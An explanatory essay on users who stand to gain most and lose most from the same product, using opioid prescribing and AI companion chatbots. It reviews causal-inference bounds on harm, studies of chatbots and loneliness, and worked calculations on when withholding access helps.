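# When the users who gain most are also those most harmed

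## What it means for the same users to gain most and be harmed most

Some products and treatments do the most good for the people they are also most likely to hurt. Opioid painkillers are a long-standing example and AI chatbots a newer one. When a doctor, legislature or company keeps vulnerable people away from such a product to protect them from harm, those people also lose the help it would have given them.

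Suppose a woman in her fifties has had back pain every day for ten years. She is depressed and rarely sleeps through the night, and her doctor prescribes an opioid, a drug in the same family as morphine. It dulls the pain enough for her to sleep and return to work part-time. But she can become dependent on it, and too much can stop her breathing, which is a greater worry when a patient is in despair. Her combination of chronic pain and depression is common. *Prevalence of Depression and Anxiety Among Adults With Chronic Pain* (Aaron, Ravyts and colleagues, 2025) pooled 376 studies covering 347,468 people with chronic pain and estimated that 39.3% had depression.

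A man of forty who lives alone after a divorce might talk to a chatbot every night until he is calm enough to sleep. It may be a companion chatbot, an AI system designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, or a general-purpose assistant that he uses the same way. He has nobody else to tell. But the chatbot may agree with his bleakest ideas, and the nightly habit may crowd out friendships he could have made. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional harms among adults as well as minors, generally in people who had turned to a chatbot for intimacy, romance or mental health support.

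Both of these people are high-benefit, high-risk users, meaning they stand to gain more from a product than the average user and also face a higher risk of harm from it.

### Three situations that look alike

"It helps, but it also does harm" can describe three different situations, and a policy that works in one may be useless in another.

Sometimes the people who gain and the people who are harmed are in different groups that are easy to tell apart. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Jonathan Wiener, 1998) cites US government figures showing that early passenger-side car airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how one weighs benefits against risks. *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (Sven Ove Hansson, 2004) contrasts two standards. Conventional risk analysis compares everyone's total benefits with everyone's total risks,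 and the airbag passes. Clinical medicine traditionally applies a stricter standard, under which the benefits to each person must outweigh the risk to that same person. The airbag probably fails that standard for children. The disagreement about fairness is serious, but having children ride in the back while adults keep the airbag resolves it in practice.

Sometimes gain and harm fall within one group, and nobody can tell beforehand which members will be harmed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) illustrates this with a product test. A company shows some users the old version of a page and others the new one, and half the users in each group click. The average effect of the change is zero. The new version may have made no difference to anybody, or it may have turned half of all users from non-clickers into clickers and the other half from clickers into non-clickers. The data look identical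 either way, because nobody observes the same user under both versions. If the outcome were being well a year later instead of clicking, the second possibility would mean that the change harmed half the population. Randomisation does not solve this problem, because it compares two groups of different people. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) restates this point for treatments that look good on average.

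What the data do allow is a range. Write p₀ for the share of people who do well without the product and p₁ for the share who do well with it. Kallus proves that the share whom the product harms lies somewhere between

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁),

and that those two numbers alone cannot narrow it further. With both at 50%, the answer could be anything from nobody to half. Knowing more about the users tightens the range. Suppose that half the users live alone, and that the share of them doing well falls from 90% to 10%, while among the rest it rises from 10% to 90%. The overall average still does not move. Yet the harmed share must now lie between 40% and 50%, and a regulator can see where most of the harm falls. Better information has turned an unpredictable harm into a case of separate groups.

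Often nobody has such information. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) considers antibiotics that leave some patients worse off than they would have been untreated. Doctors can't know before prescribing which patients those will be. According to the paper, even a patient who ends up with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis fares better than one who dies, which is the worst outcome without treatment. A doctor who withheld the drug to protect the few it harms would expose every patient to that worse outcome.

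Sometimes the same person is both helped and harmed. Adam Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Tradeoffs* gives the example of a woman in menopause whose hormone therapy wards off chronic pain and osteoporosis but may raise her risk of breast and uterine cancer. The help and the harm can also come years apart or affect different parts of a person's life. The man with the chatbot may feel better tonight and have fewer friends next spring. In such cases, it can help to trace how a product causes each effect. *Path-specific harm decomposition* separates harm that a treatment does directly from harm that runs through some intermediate change. A nightly conversation might ease distress directly but deepen it indirectly by displacing human company, in which case the displacement is the problem to work on.

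When a product helps one group and harms another, as airbags did, a rule can exclude the people it harms and still let the others benefit. This doesn't work when harm is unpredictable, because any rule that spares the eventual victims also withholds the product from people it would have helped, in proportions that even a large trial cannot determine. It also doesn't work when the same person is both helped and harmed, because excluding that person removes the help along with the harm. Measurement becomes harder too, since a study that measures mood after four weeks will record the relief and miss a dependence that sets in after a year.

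Real cases mix these. The woman with back pain is fairly sure to get some relief and some side effects, so she is both helped and harmed. Neither she nor her doctor can know whether she will be among the patients who overdose.

### Baseline risk, treatment effect, net benefit, vulnerability

People arguing about these users most often go wrong by confusing how badly off the users are with what the product does to them. Four terms distinguish the two.

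*Baseline risk* is a person's chance of a bad outcome if they don't use the product. If 10 in 100 patients like the woman with back pain would be hospitalized this year without taking any opioid, her baseline risk of hospitalization is 10%.

A *treatment effect* is the change in a person's outcomes that a product, or its removal, causes. If a drug raises a patient's chance of being hospitalized from 10% to 12%, its effect is 2 percentage points, because the patient would have had a 10% chance without it. The effect of removing a product may not be the exact opposite of the effect of starting it.

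A treatment that cuts a risk by a quarter takes a patient at 40% down to 30% and a patient at 4% down to 3%, so the same relative effect reduces the first patient's risk by ten times as many percentage points. Doctors rely on this when they reserve more expensive or riskier treatments for people at high baseline risk. They are much less sure how the relative effect varies from person to person. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that used data from 162 randomised trials to predict who would benefit. Just over a third found differences between patients that were both credible and large enough to matter in the clinic. Models that sorted patients by baseline risk met the reviewers' test of credibility 87% of the time, compared with 32% for models that tried to estimate each patient's treatment effect directly.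 This gap matters for tailoring access to individuals, because it is much easier to identify who is at high risk than who will benefit.

*Net benefit* is expected gain minus expected harm, on one scale, compared with what the person would otherwise have. If a drug brings a patient 6 points of wellbeing at an expected cost of 4, but physiotherapy would have brought 3 at no cost, the drug's net benefit is minus 1. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) puts the negative case formally. A treatment does "interventionist harm" to a patient with known features L when

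E[utility with treatment | L] < E[utility without treatment | L].

Both sides of the comparison are averages over patients who share those features, so experiments can estimate them, whereas experiments cannot estimate the share of people harmed in Kallus's example. But the definition misses harm to unlucky individuals when their group's average is good. The comparison also depends heavily on the alternative. For the man with the chatbot, the realistic alternative may be talking to no one that evening rather than seeing a therapist.

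A *vulnerability* is a feature of a person or their situation that makes a particular harm more likely or harder to recover from. Living alone, for instance, makes an opioid overdose more dangerous because nobody is there to call an ambulance. Vulnerability to one harm doesn't imply vulnerability to another, so a man may be vulnerable to emotional dependence on a chatbot but able to spot a scam.

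### What a decision-maker can do

The available responses come down to five, though they combine.

- Leave access alone. This can go together with harm reduction, which lowers the damage done by a risky activity without requiring people to stop.
- Restrict everyone, as with one ceiling on opioid doses for all patients.
- Restrict a category, such as everyone under 18. A limit on a category this broad is still a blanket restriction, because it takes no account of differences within it.
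- Adapt to the individual, changing what a person is offered as signs of their own need and risk appear.
- Change the product, so that it does less damage to whoever uses it.

Restrictions also cause harms that are easy to overlook. Wiener calls the danger a rule is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the new dangers it creates "countervailing risks". In one of his examples, a ban on asbestos prevents cancers but might also remove the ideal lining for car brakes and so increase road deaths. He uses his examples to show how common such trade-offs are, but he does not vouch for each one and says some claims of this kind are no doubt exaggerated.

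His treatment of airbags also shows why changing the product differs from the other responses. Weakening or disconnecting an airbag saves children at the expense of adults, while a "smart" airbag could save more of both. That possibility matters most when the same person is both helped and harmed, because no rule about who gets access can prevent the harm without also denying the benefit. Until someone invents the better product, however, the choice among the other responses remains.

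### The case of AI companions

In *Synthetic companions, real risks*, a commentary for the American Institute for Boys and Men, the behavioural scientist Rupert Gill (2025) describes a "vulnerability paradox", in which the young people who might benefit most from AI companions also seem the most exposed to harm. Gill compares the products to painkillers, which can create dependence while relieving pain. The fuller document behind the commentary, *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection* (2025), lists groups in which the institute sees benefits and risks concentrated, including socially isolated boys and young men, those with autism or ADHD, children going through bereavement, divorce or bullying, and those who already have emotional or behavioural problems.

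Some of the supporting figures concern who uses the products. In one survey that Gill cites, more than half of the men who used AI for romantic or sexual companionship scored above a standard threshold for risk of depression. In a British survey, a quarter of vulnerable children said they would rather talk to an AI than to a real person, against 12% of other children. These figures are evidence of need and demand, but they don't measure whether chatbots do these users more good, or more harm, than they do anyone else. Gill also cites survey, clinical and interview research in which vulnerable users formed deeper attachments and suffered more when access stopped, which comes closer to evidence of harm. But Gill calls the evidence base "threadbare" and lists the effect on vulnerable, neurodivergent and socially anxious users among the things nobody yet knows with much confidence. The overlap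 is plausible, but researchers have not measured it well.

The institute's document concludes from this that companies should "prove then scale" rather than "ship and see". They would have to show that their companions support emotional regulation, social development and offline life, particularly among vulnerable young people, before deploying them more widely. Gill compares this to medicines, where society usually asks for proof of safety before letting adolescents use a psychologically active treatment unsupervised. Gill does not favour a blanket ban on minors, partly because it could deprive some teenagers of the only "listening ear" they regularly use. But a demand for proof can have the same effect until the proof exists. Gill would therefore allow carefully governed experiments in the meantime, and the longer document estimates that a programme of ten studies could give regulators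 usable evidence within two years.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They describe the evidence on companions as early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on social health. They cite OpenAI data in which about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment and about 0.07%, or roughly 490,000 people, showed signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. They raise the concern that people with existing mental health problems may spend more time with chatbots than others do and may also be more likely to get worse through them, but they find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health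 issue. Without knowing users' baseline risk, nobody can tell from the 490,000 figure how many of those people would have been in crisis anyway, or how many others would have been in crisis without the chatbot.

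## Why need, benefit and danger concentrate in the same people

Lonely people turn to chatbots, and many depressed patients with chronic pain take opioids for years. This doesn't show that they benefit most from these products. A person may need relief more than others do, use more of a product, or get more benefit from each pill or hour of conversation, and any one of these can be true without the others.

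Suppose a chatbot lowers loneliness by 3 points on a 100-point scale among people who talk to it for 30 minutes a day, and by 6 points among lonelier people who talk to it for 60. The lonelier group gains twice as much, but only because it uses the chatbot for twice as long. Both groups gain a tenth of a point for each daily minute. If harm is also proportional to use, the lonelier group will suffer twice the harm too. Heavier use is therefore enough to concentrate gains and harms in the same people. Whether lonelier people also gain more per minute matters when someone proposes a time limit, because the limit might then remove the most helpful minutes.

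People who need a product can also be at greater risk from it, for four reasons. They seek it out, use more of it and have fewer alternatives, and the condition that creates their need may also raise their risk.

### People in need seek the product out

In opioid care, researchers call it adverse selection when the patients at highest risk of harm receive the most opioids. Rogers, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *Adverse Selection?*, looked for this pattern in Australia. They linked a health questionnaire for people aged 45 and over in New South Wales to a year of pharmacy records, excluding anyone with a history of cancer. They compared 19,816 people who had received at least one opioid prescription with 79,882 who had received none.

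The contrast was sharpest for the 3,624 people on long-term treatment, meaning at least 90 days and at least three prescriptions for larger-than-usual quantities. Of these, 44.5% reported moderate or worse psychological distress, compared with 20.0% of people who received no opioids. They were also more likely to have been in treatment for depression in the past month (21.7% vs. 7.1%) and to fall in the lowest band of physical functioning (28.8% vs. 5.2%).

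When Rogers and colleagues adjusted for 27 characteristics, the strongest predictors of opioid use were signs of pain and disability, such as osteoarthritis treatment and poor physical function. This is good evidence that opioid users had greater need, and it suggests that adverse selection arises largely because doctors respond to suffering. The study doesn't show whether opioid users also benefited more, because it tracked prescriptions and not pain relief. The sample was limited to people on social security benefits, and only 19% of those invited to the original survey had answered it.

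People in need seek out chatbots too. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months and found that those who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform of chatbots with invented personalities. Those with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started using them while lonely or grieving,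 or after a breakup.

### They use more of it

The evidence of heavier use is strong for opioids. The Australian long-term patients averaged 14.9 opioid prescriptions a year, compared with 1.5 for people on short courses. Part of that gap results from the definition of long-term use, which Rogers and colleagues based on the number of large prescriptions.

Data on doses show the pattern without that circularity. Richards, Mahtani and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with the prescribing of high-dose opioids in primary care*, pooled six studies covering 4.2 million patients on opioids, of whom 3.6% took high doses. Most of the studies defined a high dose as at least about 90 to 100 milligrams of morphine a day, or the equivalent. Patients on high doses were 38% more likely to have depression and 44% more likely to be unemployed than those on lower doses, although each figure comes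 from only two of the studies.

Owen-Smith, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Chronic pain diagnoses and opioid dispensings among insured individuals*, matched American patients with a psychiatric diagnosis to patients of the same age and sex without one.

| Diagnosis | Chronic pain: patients | Chronic pain: matched controls | Long-term opioids: patients | Long-term opioids: matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
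| Major depression (65,750 patients) | 62.4% | 39.8% | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Bipolar disorder (38,117 patients) | 61.5% | 40.3% | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| Schizophrenia (12,916 patients) | 47.2% | 42.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

More frequent pain alone can't explain the opioid figures for depression. If depressed patients in pain had received long-term opioids at the same rate as other patients in pain, fewer than 4% of all depressed patients would have been on them, but 10.1% were. More severe pain might explain some of the rest, because a diagnosis doesn't record how bad the pain is. Adverse selection doesn't extend to every serious mental illness. After Owen-Smith and colleagues adjusted for income, other illnesses and use of health care, patients with schizophrenia were less likely than their controls to have a chronic pain diagnosis and no more likely to be on long-term opioids.

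Among chatbot users, the link between need and heavy use is less clear. In the Stanford study, users with small social networks didn't use Character.AI more intensively than others, and single people used it less intensively than people in relationships. But people with small networks were more inclined to treat the chatbots as companions and to share personal matters with them. Isolation may therefore lead people to have more social conversations with chatbots, as Folk and Dunn found, without increasing the total time they spend with them.

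### They have fewer alternatives

The long-term opioid patients in Australia were poorer than people who took no opioids. Over half (56.4%) had household incomes below A$20,000 a year, compared with 39.3% of people who took none. Only a third had private health insurance, compared with half, and fewer lived in a major city. These circumstances make physiotherapists and pain clinics harder to reach.

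Lacking an alternative treatment can raise a drug's net benefit for a patient even if the drug works no better for them than for anyone else. In the earlier example, the drug came out 1 point worse than physiotherapy, but it would be 2 points better than nothing for a patient who can't get physiotherapy. Of the four mechanisms, this one gives the best reason to expect that vulnerable people really do gain more.

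How far the argument applies to chatbots depends on the alternative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. The man who talks to a chatbot every night after his divorce has no fellow student to talk to, so the better result for student pairs may not count against his habit. The journal result might, because he could keep a journal. But most of the students were presumably less isolated than he is.

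### The condition behind the need also raises the risk

Depression often accompanies chronic pain, and it also makes opioids more dangerous to have in the house. Owen-Smith and colleagues describe people with serious mental illness as the group most at risk of developing opioid-related problems. Benzodiazepines, sedatives that doctors prescribe for anxiety and insomnia, add to the danger because they can slow breathing further when combined with an opioid. Richards and colleagues found that patients on high opioid doses were about three times as likely as other opioid patients to be taking them. That figure is uncertain because the studies disagreed widely, and it fell to about one and a half times when the two largest were left out.

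Something similar happens in conversations with chatbots. In the Stanford study, 237 participants also donated their chat histories. Among conversations in which users disclosed a great deal about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. A user in distress can gain more from a good reply, and be harmed more by a bad one, than a user chatting about films. Direct testing is needed to show how well chatbots respond at such moments.

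The same trait can also make a person enjoy a chatbot more and depend on it more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people who tended to become more attached to others were lonelier after four weeks of chatbot use, controlling for their initial loneliness. People who had already used companion chatbots ended up more emotionally dependent. Both findings are exploratory, and the researchers warn that neither establishes a cause.

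### What chatbots do to loneliness

Much of the early evidence of benefit came from users' own accounts. In a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, a small minority credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey was published in 2024 but covered a version built on GPT-3, an older language model. Such accounts deserve to be taken seriously, and they are a reason to be careful about withdrawing a chatbot from someone who relies on it. But they don't establish how often Replika helped. The survey had no comparison group, and people who had found the app useless or upsetting were less likely to be still using it. Anyone who had died by suicide could not reply. A person who got through a bad night also can't know for certain what would have happened without the app.

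De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, criticised the Replika survey because lonely people select themselves into using such apps, and ran experiments instead. In one, they recruited 601 people online and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A further group talked to a chatbot they had been told was human. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube did. In a second experiment, an AI companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

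The researchers excluded about half the participants in the 15-minute experiment, mostly for misreading a question about the survey itself, which left 296. The results held when the researchers included those people. A more serious limitation is that the experiment shows only that people feel less lonely straight after a friendly conversation, not whether they will be less lonely a year later.

Longer experiments have found less effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the two groups, 183 people in total, showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or human relationships. The word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

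In the largest trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but after a month they were more attached than people given a cool one, and their emotional and social health was no different. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This is the clearest experimental sign that a chatbot's design can increase attachment without improving wellbeing, but the participants were mostly members of the general public, not people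 in distress.

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran their trial with 981 people over 28 days. Each participant used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day in one of nine conditions, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, impersonal or free conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, had caused either change.

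The finding that drew more attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But people were randomly assigned only a version of the chatbot, and chose for themselves how long to talk. Most also talked very little. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was under 28, so we can learn little from the trial about a man who spends his evenings with a chatbot.

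For effects over a year, researchers have had to rely on observational studies. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. People who increased their social chatbot use tended to report feeling more emotionally isolated four months later, based on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, increased use did not predict a significant decline. On both measures, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn attributes the difference to social connection being a more stable trait that is harder to shift in either direction. That is plausible, but the results may also differ because a single question is a crude measure.

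Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys over the year, but only 979 answered all of them. "Social purposes" also included asking for advice about life decisions, which is fairly different from companionship. Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

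The Stanford team has since tried the same approach with Character.AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Earlier use had no direct link to later wellbeing. It had an indirect one, because heavily engaged users tended to stay that way, and those who were heavily engaged at the second survey reported less wellbeing and less time with others in person. These indirect links were tiny, at two or three hundredths of a standard deviation. The researchers also measured time with other people only at the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing, so they can't establish which changed first. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who were becoming depressed may have stopped seeing friends and talked to chatbots instead.

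### Why heavy users would be lonelier either way

Suppose one user starts at 70 on a 100-point loneliness scale and talks to a chatbot for 60 minutes a day, while another starts at 30 and talks for 10. If each daily minute lowers loneliness by a tenth of a point, they end at 64 and 29. If each minute raises it by a tenth of a point, they end at 76 and 31. In both cases the heavy user is still much lonelier, so a researcher who surveys them only at the end will find that heavy use goes with loneliness whether the chatbot helped or harmed them.

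Measuring loneliness at the start and adjusting for it, as Fang and colleagues did, accounts for the difference between 70 and 30 but not for anything that happens during the study. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves and other upheavals for this reason, but such a list would miss a depression that deepens slowly.

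The same problem affects the Reddit analysis that accompanied the Aalto University interviews. Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparison groups' posts did. If people tend to start using a companion when their lives are going badly, some of those signs would have appeared without it.

The Stanford cross-sectional study is the least able to separate cause from effect, because it surveyed everyone only once. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot. Zhang and colleagues say that unhappy people may be more likely to look for companionship there. More intensive use overall was associated with higher wellbeing, but that link may not be causal either. The intensity scale also included questions about emotional connection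 to the chatbots, so it partly measured how much people liked the chatbots.

Random assignment solves the problem because chance, and not loneliness, decides who gets the chatbot. To learn whether vulnerable users gain more than others, a researcher would measure vulnerability first, then assign some people in each group to have access and some to go without. The quantity of interest is

D = (V₁ − V₀) − (O₁ − O₀),

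where V₁ and V₀ are the average outcomes of vulnerable people with and without access, and O₁ and O₀ are the same averages for everyone else. If higher scores are better, a positive D means that vulnerable people gain more from access. It doesn't mean they gain more per hour, since they might just have used the chatbot for longer. To separate those, the researcher would also have to assign different amounts of use at random.

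### Whether the most vulnerable gain the most

So far this is an assumption, because none of the chatbot studies above shows that the most vulnerable users get the most benefit, either in total or per hour. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people at all. Zhang and colleagues list loneliness, prior mental health and offline support among the factors that future work must examine to explain who benefits.

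Fang and colleagues reported results by people's starting condition. Among participants who already socialised little, those assigned personal conversations ended up socialising less than those left to choose their own topics. Among participants who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot, personal conversations and the more expressive voice were both associated with lower dependence by the end. These results suggest that the best design may differ from user to user. They don't show whether either group would have been better off with no chatbot, because the study only compared kinds of chatbot use. The lonelier participants also became somewhat less lonely over the month, but people with extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time anyway.

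The Replika trial had the missing comparison group, who played word games, and it set out to test whether vulnerable people were more likely to report social effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* draws a narrower finding from it. People who wanted social connection more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This finding describes who feels affected, but it doesn't establish that lonely people ended up less lonely than they would have been without the chatbot.

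The Stanford study asked the question directly of its survey data. If companionship from a chatbot made up for a lack of friends, it should go with better wellbeing among isolated users than among well-connected ones. Zhang and colleagues found no such difference, and their data favoured the model without one by about 6.5 to 1. Overall intensity of use gave another answer. In their regression, the difference in wellbeing that goes with one standard deviation more use is

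0.25 − 0.11n,

where n is the size of a person's close network, in standard deviations above or below average. For someone with a small network (n = −1) that comes to 0.36, and for someone with a large one (n = 1) it comes to 0.14. The paper interprets this as heavy use weakening the benefit of having friends. Read from the other side, the same numbers mean that heavier use went with higher wellbeing most strongly among isolated people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own summary, says that intense use among people with small networks went with poor wellbeing, which is hard to square with that result. Since the survey can't separate cause from selection, it supports neither a warning that chatbots harm isolated users in particular nor a claim that they help them most.

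Opioid research has a similar gap. Richards and colleagues note that an overview of the evidence on high-dose opioids for chronic non-cancer pain found no usable studies or data. Doctors therefore know very little about how much patients gain from high doses, though they know a good deal about which patients receive them.

The question stays open partly because measuring D takes so many participants. In a trial with equal arms in which half the participants are vulnerable, the margin of error on D is twice the margin on the average effect, so detecting a difference takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Such a trial would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, though adjusting for starting scores would reduce that number. With 183 participants, the Replika trial could reliably have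 detected only a difference of around 0.8 or more. The trial by Kirk and colleagues was much nearer the necessary size, but it recruited from the general population, where severely lonely people are a minority, and a smaller vulnerable group raises the number needed.

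## How to calculate whether withholding access helps

Doctors and companies have to decide who may use a product long before researchers establish who gains most from it. Withholding the product helps a person only if the product's expected harm to them exceeds its expected benefit, both measured against what they would actually have instead. High risk alone doesn't justify withholding it, because a person at high risk may gain enough to be better off with the product. Even a low risk may outweigh the benefit for someone who gains almost nothing.

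### A worked example

Suppose the man who talks to a chatbot every night gains 10 units of wellbeing a year from it. With probability p, the chatbot also causes a breakdown he would otherwise have avoided, which lowers his wellbeing by 100 units. His expected loss is 100p, so his net benefit from unrestricted access is 10 − 100p.

The company could offer him a safer version that, say, ends long conversations late at night. He gains only 8 units from it, but it halves the chance of a breakdown, so his net benefit is 8 − 50p. If the company denies him access, his net benefit is zero.

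| Chance of breakdown (p) | Unrestricted access | Safer version | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 4% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 12% | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 16% | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −10 | −2 | 0 |

Switching to the safer version reduces his benefit by 2 units and his expected harm by 50p units. These reductions are equal when p is 4%, so unrestricted access is best below 4%. Above that, the safer version is best until its expected harm, also 50p, equals its benefit of 8 units, at 16%. Above 16%, the company should withhold access.

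With no safer version, giving access has an expected value of 10 − 100p and withholding it has a value of 0, so withholding is better when p is above 10%. For a man whose risk is between 10% and 16%, the right decision therefore depends on whether anyone has built the safer version.

In practice the company won't know p. Suppose it thinks his risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. His expected risk is then 11%, and the safer version is the best choice, at 2.5 units. If a perfect test showed which risk he has, the company would give him unrestricted access at 2% (8 units) and none at 20% (0 units), for an average of 4 units. The test would therefore be worth 1.5 units to someone in his position. An unreliable test would be worth less, and possibly nothing.

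### What the example assumes

Scoring "no access" as zero assumes that he has no alternative and that losing the chatbot does him no harm. If he would phone his sister instead, and gain 3 units from that at no risk, withholding becomes best once his risk exceeds 10% rather than 16%. If he already relies on the chatbot and losing it would harm him by 5 units, withholding becomes best only above 26%. The best decision can therefore differ between two people with the same risk if only one of them already uses the chatbot.

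The example also defines p as the chance that the chatbot *causes* a breakdown. If 12% of men like him have a breakdown while using the chatbot, but 5% would have one without it, p is the difference, 7%. If no safer version exists, a company that mistook the 12% for p would deny him access, although he stands to gain 3 units from keeping it.

A third assumption is that a 10% chance of losing 100 units is as bad as a certain loss of 10. Someone who especially dreads a breakdown might count it as a loss of 200, which would halve every threshold. Whether the man or the company should choose that number is an ethical question. The example also ignores effects on other people, which matter for a product like opioids because someone else in the house may take the pills.

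### Refusing first opioid prescriptions

*Predicting High-Risk Opioid Prescriptions Before They Are Given* (Hastings, Howison and Inman, 2019) reports a calculation like this, using data on 70,153 people in Rhode Island who received a first opioid prescription through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Within five years, 6.0% had been diagnosed with opioid dependence, abuse or poisoning, or had been treated for opioid use disorder, the clinical term for opioid addiction.

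The researchers trained models to predict these outcomes from 560 variables describing the year before the prescription, such as diagnoses, other medicines, wages and arrests. Given one patient who had a bad outcome and one who didn't, their best model assigned the higher risk to the right one 79% of the time.

They then simulated a policy of refusing opioids to every patient above a chosen level of predicted risk. Call the cost of one bad outcome C_A and the cost to a patient of going without an opioid C_H. (The paper calls the second a "hassle cost", though it may include lost work because of pain.) The researchers assumed that refusing the prescription would always prevent the bad outcome. Each refused patient who would have had one then saves C_A − C_H, and every other refused patient simply loses C_H. With TP patients of the first kind and FP of the second, the policy's net benefit is

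TP(C_A − C_H) − FP × C_H,

which is positive when

TP / (TP + FP) > C_H / C_A.

Refusing access helps when the share of flagged patients who would be harmed is greater than the loss from going without access divided by the loss from the harm. The invented example used the same rule for the case with no safer version, where dividing 10 units by 100 gave a threshold of 10%.

In the riskiest tenth of patients, 23.3% later had a bad outcome. Hastings and colleagues roughly estimate the cost of each bad outcome at $450,000, based on the value the US government places on a life, the yearly cost of opioid use disorder and the chance of recovery. Refusing these patients opioids therefore helps if going without does each of them less than $104,850 of harm (23.3% of $450,000).

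The researchers think the true cost is probably lower than that. They cite a trial in which opioids and other painkillers relieved acute pain about equally well, and observational studies that found no advantage for opioids over longer periods. But they say the cost is hard to quantify, and the result depends on it. Among 1,000 patients in the riskiest tenth, refusal would prevent 233 bad outcomes and save about $105 million.

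| Cost of going without, per patient | As a share of $450,000 | Total cost for 1,000 patients | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 11.1% | $50 million | gain of $55 million |
| $100,000 | 22.2% | $100 million | gain of $5 million |
| $120,000 | 26.7% | $120 million | loss of $15 million |

If untreated pain costs $120,000, the break-even share is 26.7%. Fewer patients than that would come to harm, so the policy does more damage than good. But $120,000 is only 14% above the break-even cost, and nobody has measured the cost of untreated pain that precisely. The result is just as sensitive to the cost of a bad outcome. If that were about $515,000 instead of $450,000, the policy would break even again.

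### When the patients at most risk also lose most

Hastings and colleagues use one value of C_H for every patient, which hides any link between need and risk. The Australian and American prescribing data suggest such a link, since the patients most at risk also tend to be in more pain and to have less money for other treatment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that going without an opioid costs each patient in the riskiest tenth $150,000 and every other patient $50,000, for an average of $60,000. Refusing an opioid to a patient in the riskiest tenth avoids an expected harm of $104,850. An analyst who subtracted the average cost would conclude that each refusal saves $44,850, but the cost to these patients is $150,000, so each refusal loses $45,150.

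The patients most at risk might instead gain less than others do, since some of the observational studies that Hastings and colleagues cite found more psychological impairment among patients on stronger opioids. The trial they cite can't settle this, because it compared single doses given for acute pain in an emergency department and provides little evidence about people who have had back pain for years.

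Averaging over a group also hides differences in risk. Half of the riskiest tenth might have a 30% chance of harm and the other half 16.6%. If going without costs each person $90,000, refusing the whole group helps on average. But each person in the lower-risk half would lose $90,000 to avoid an expected harm of $74,700, so they should keep their prescriptions.

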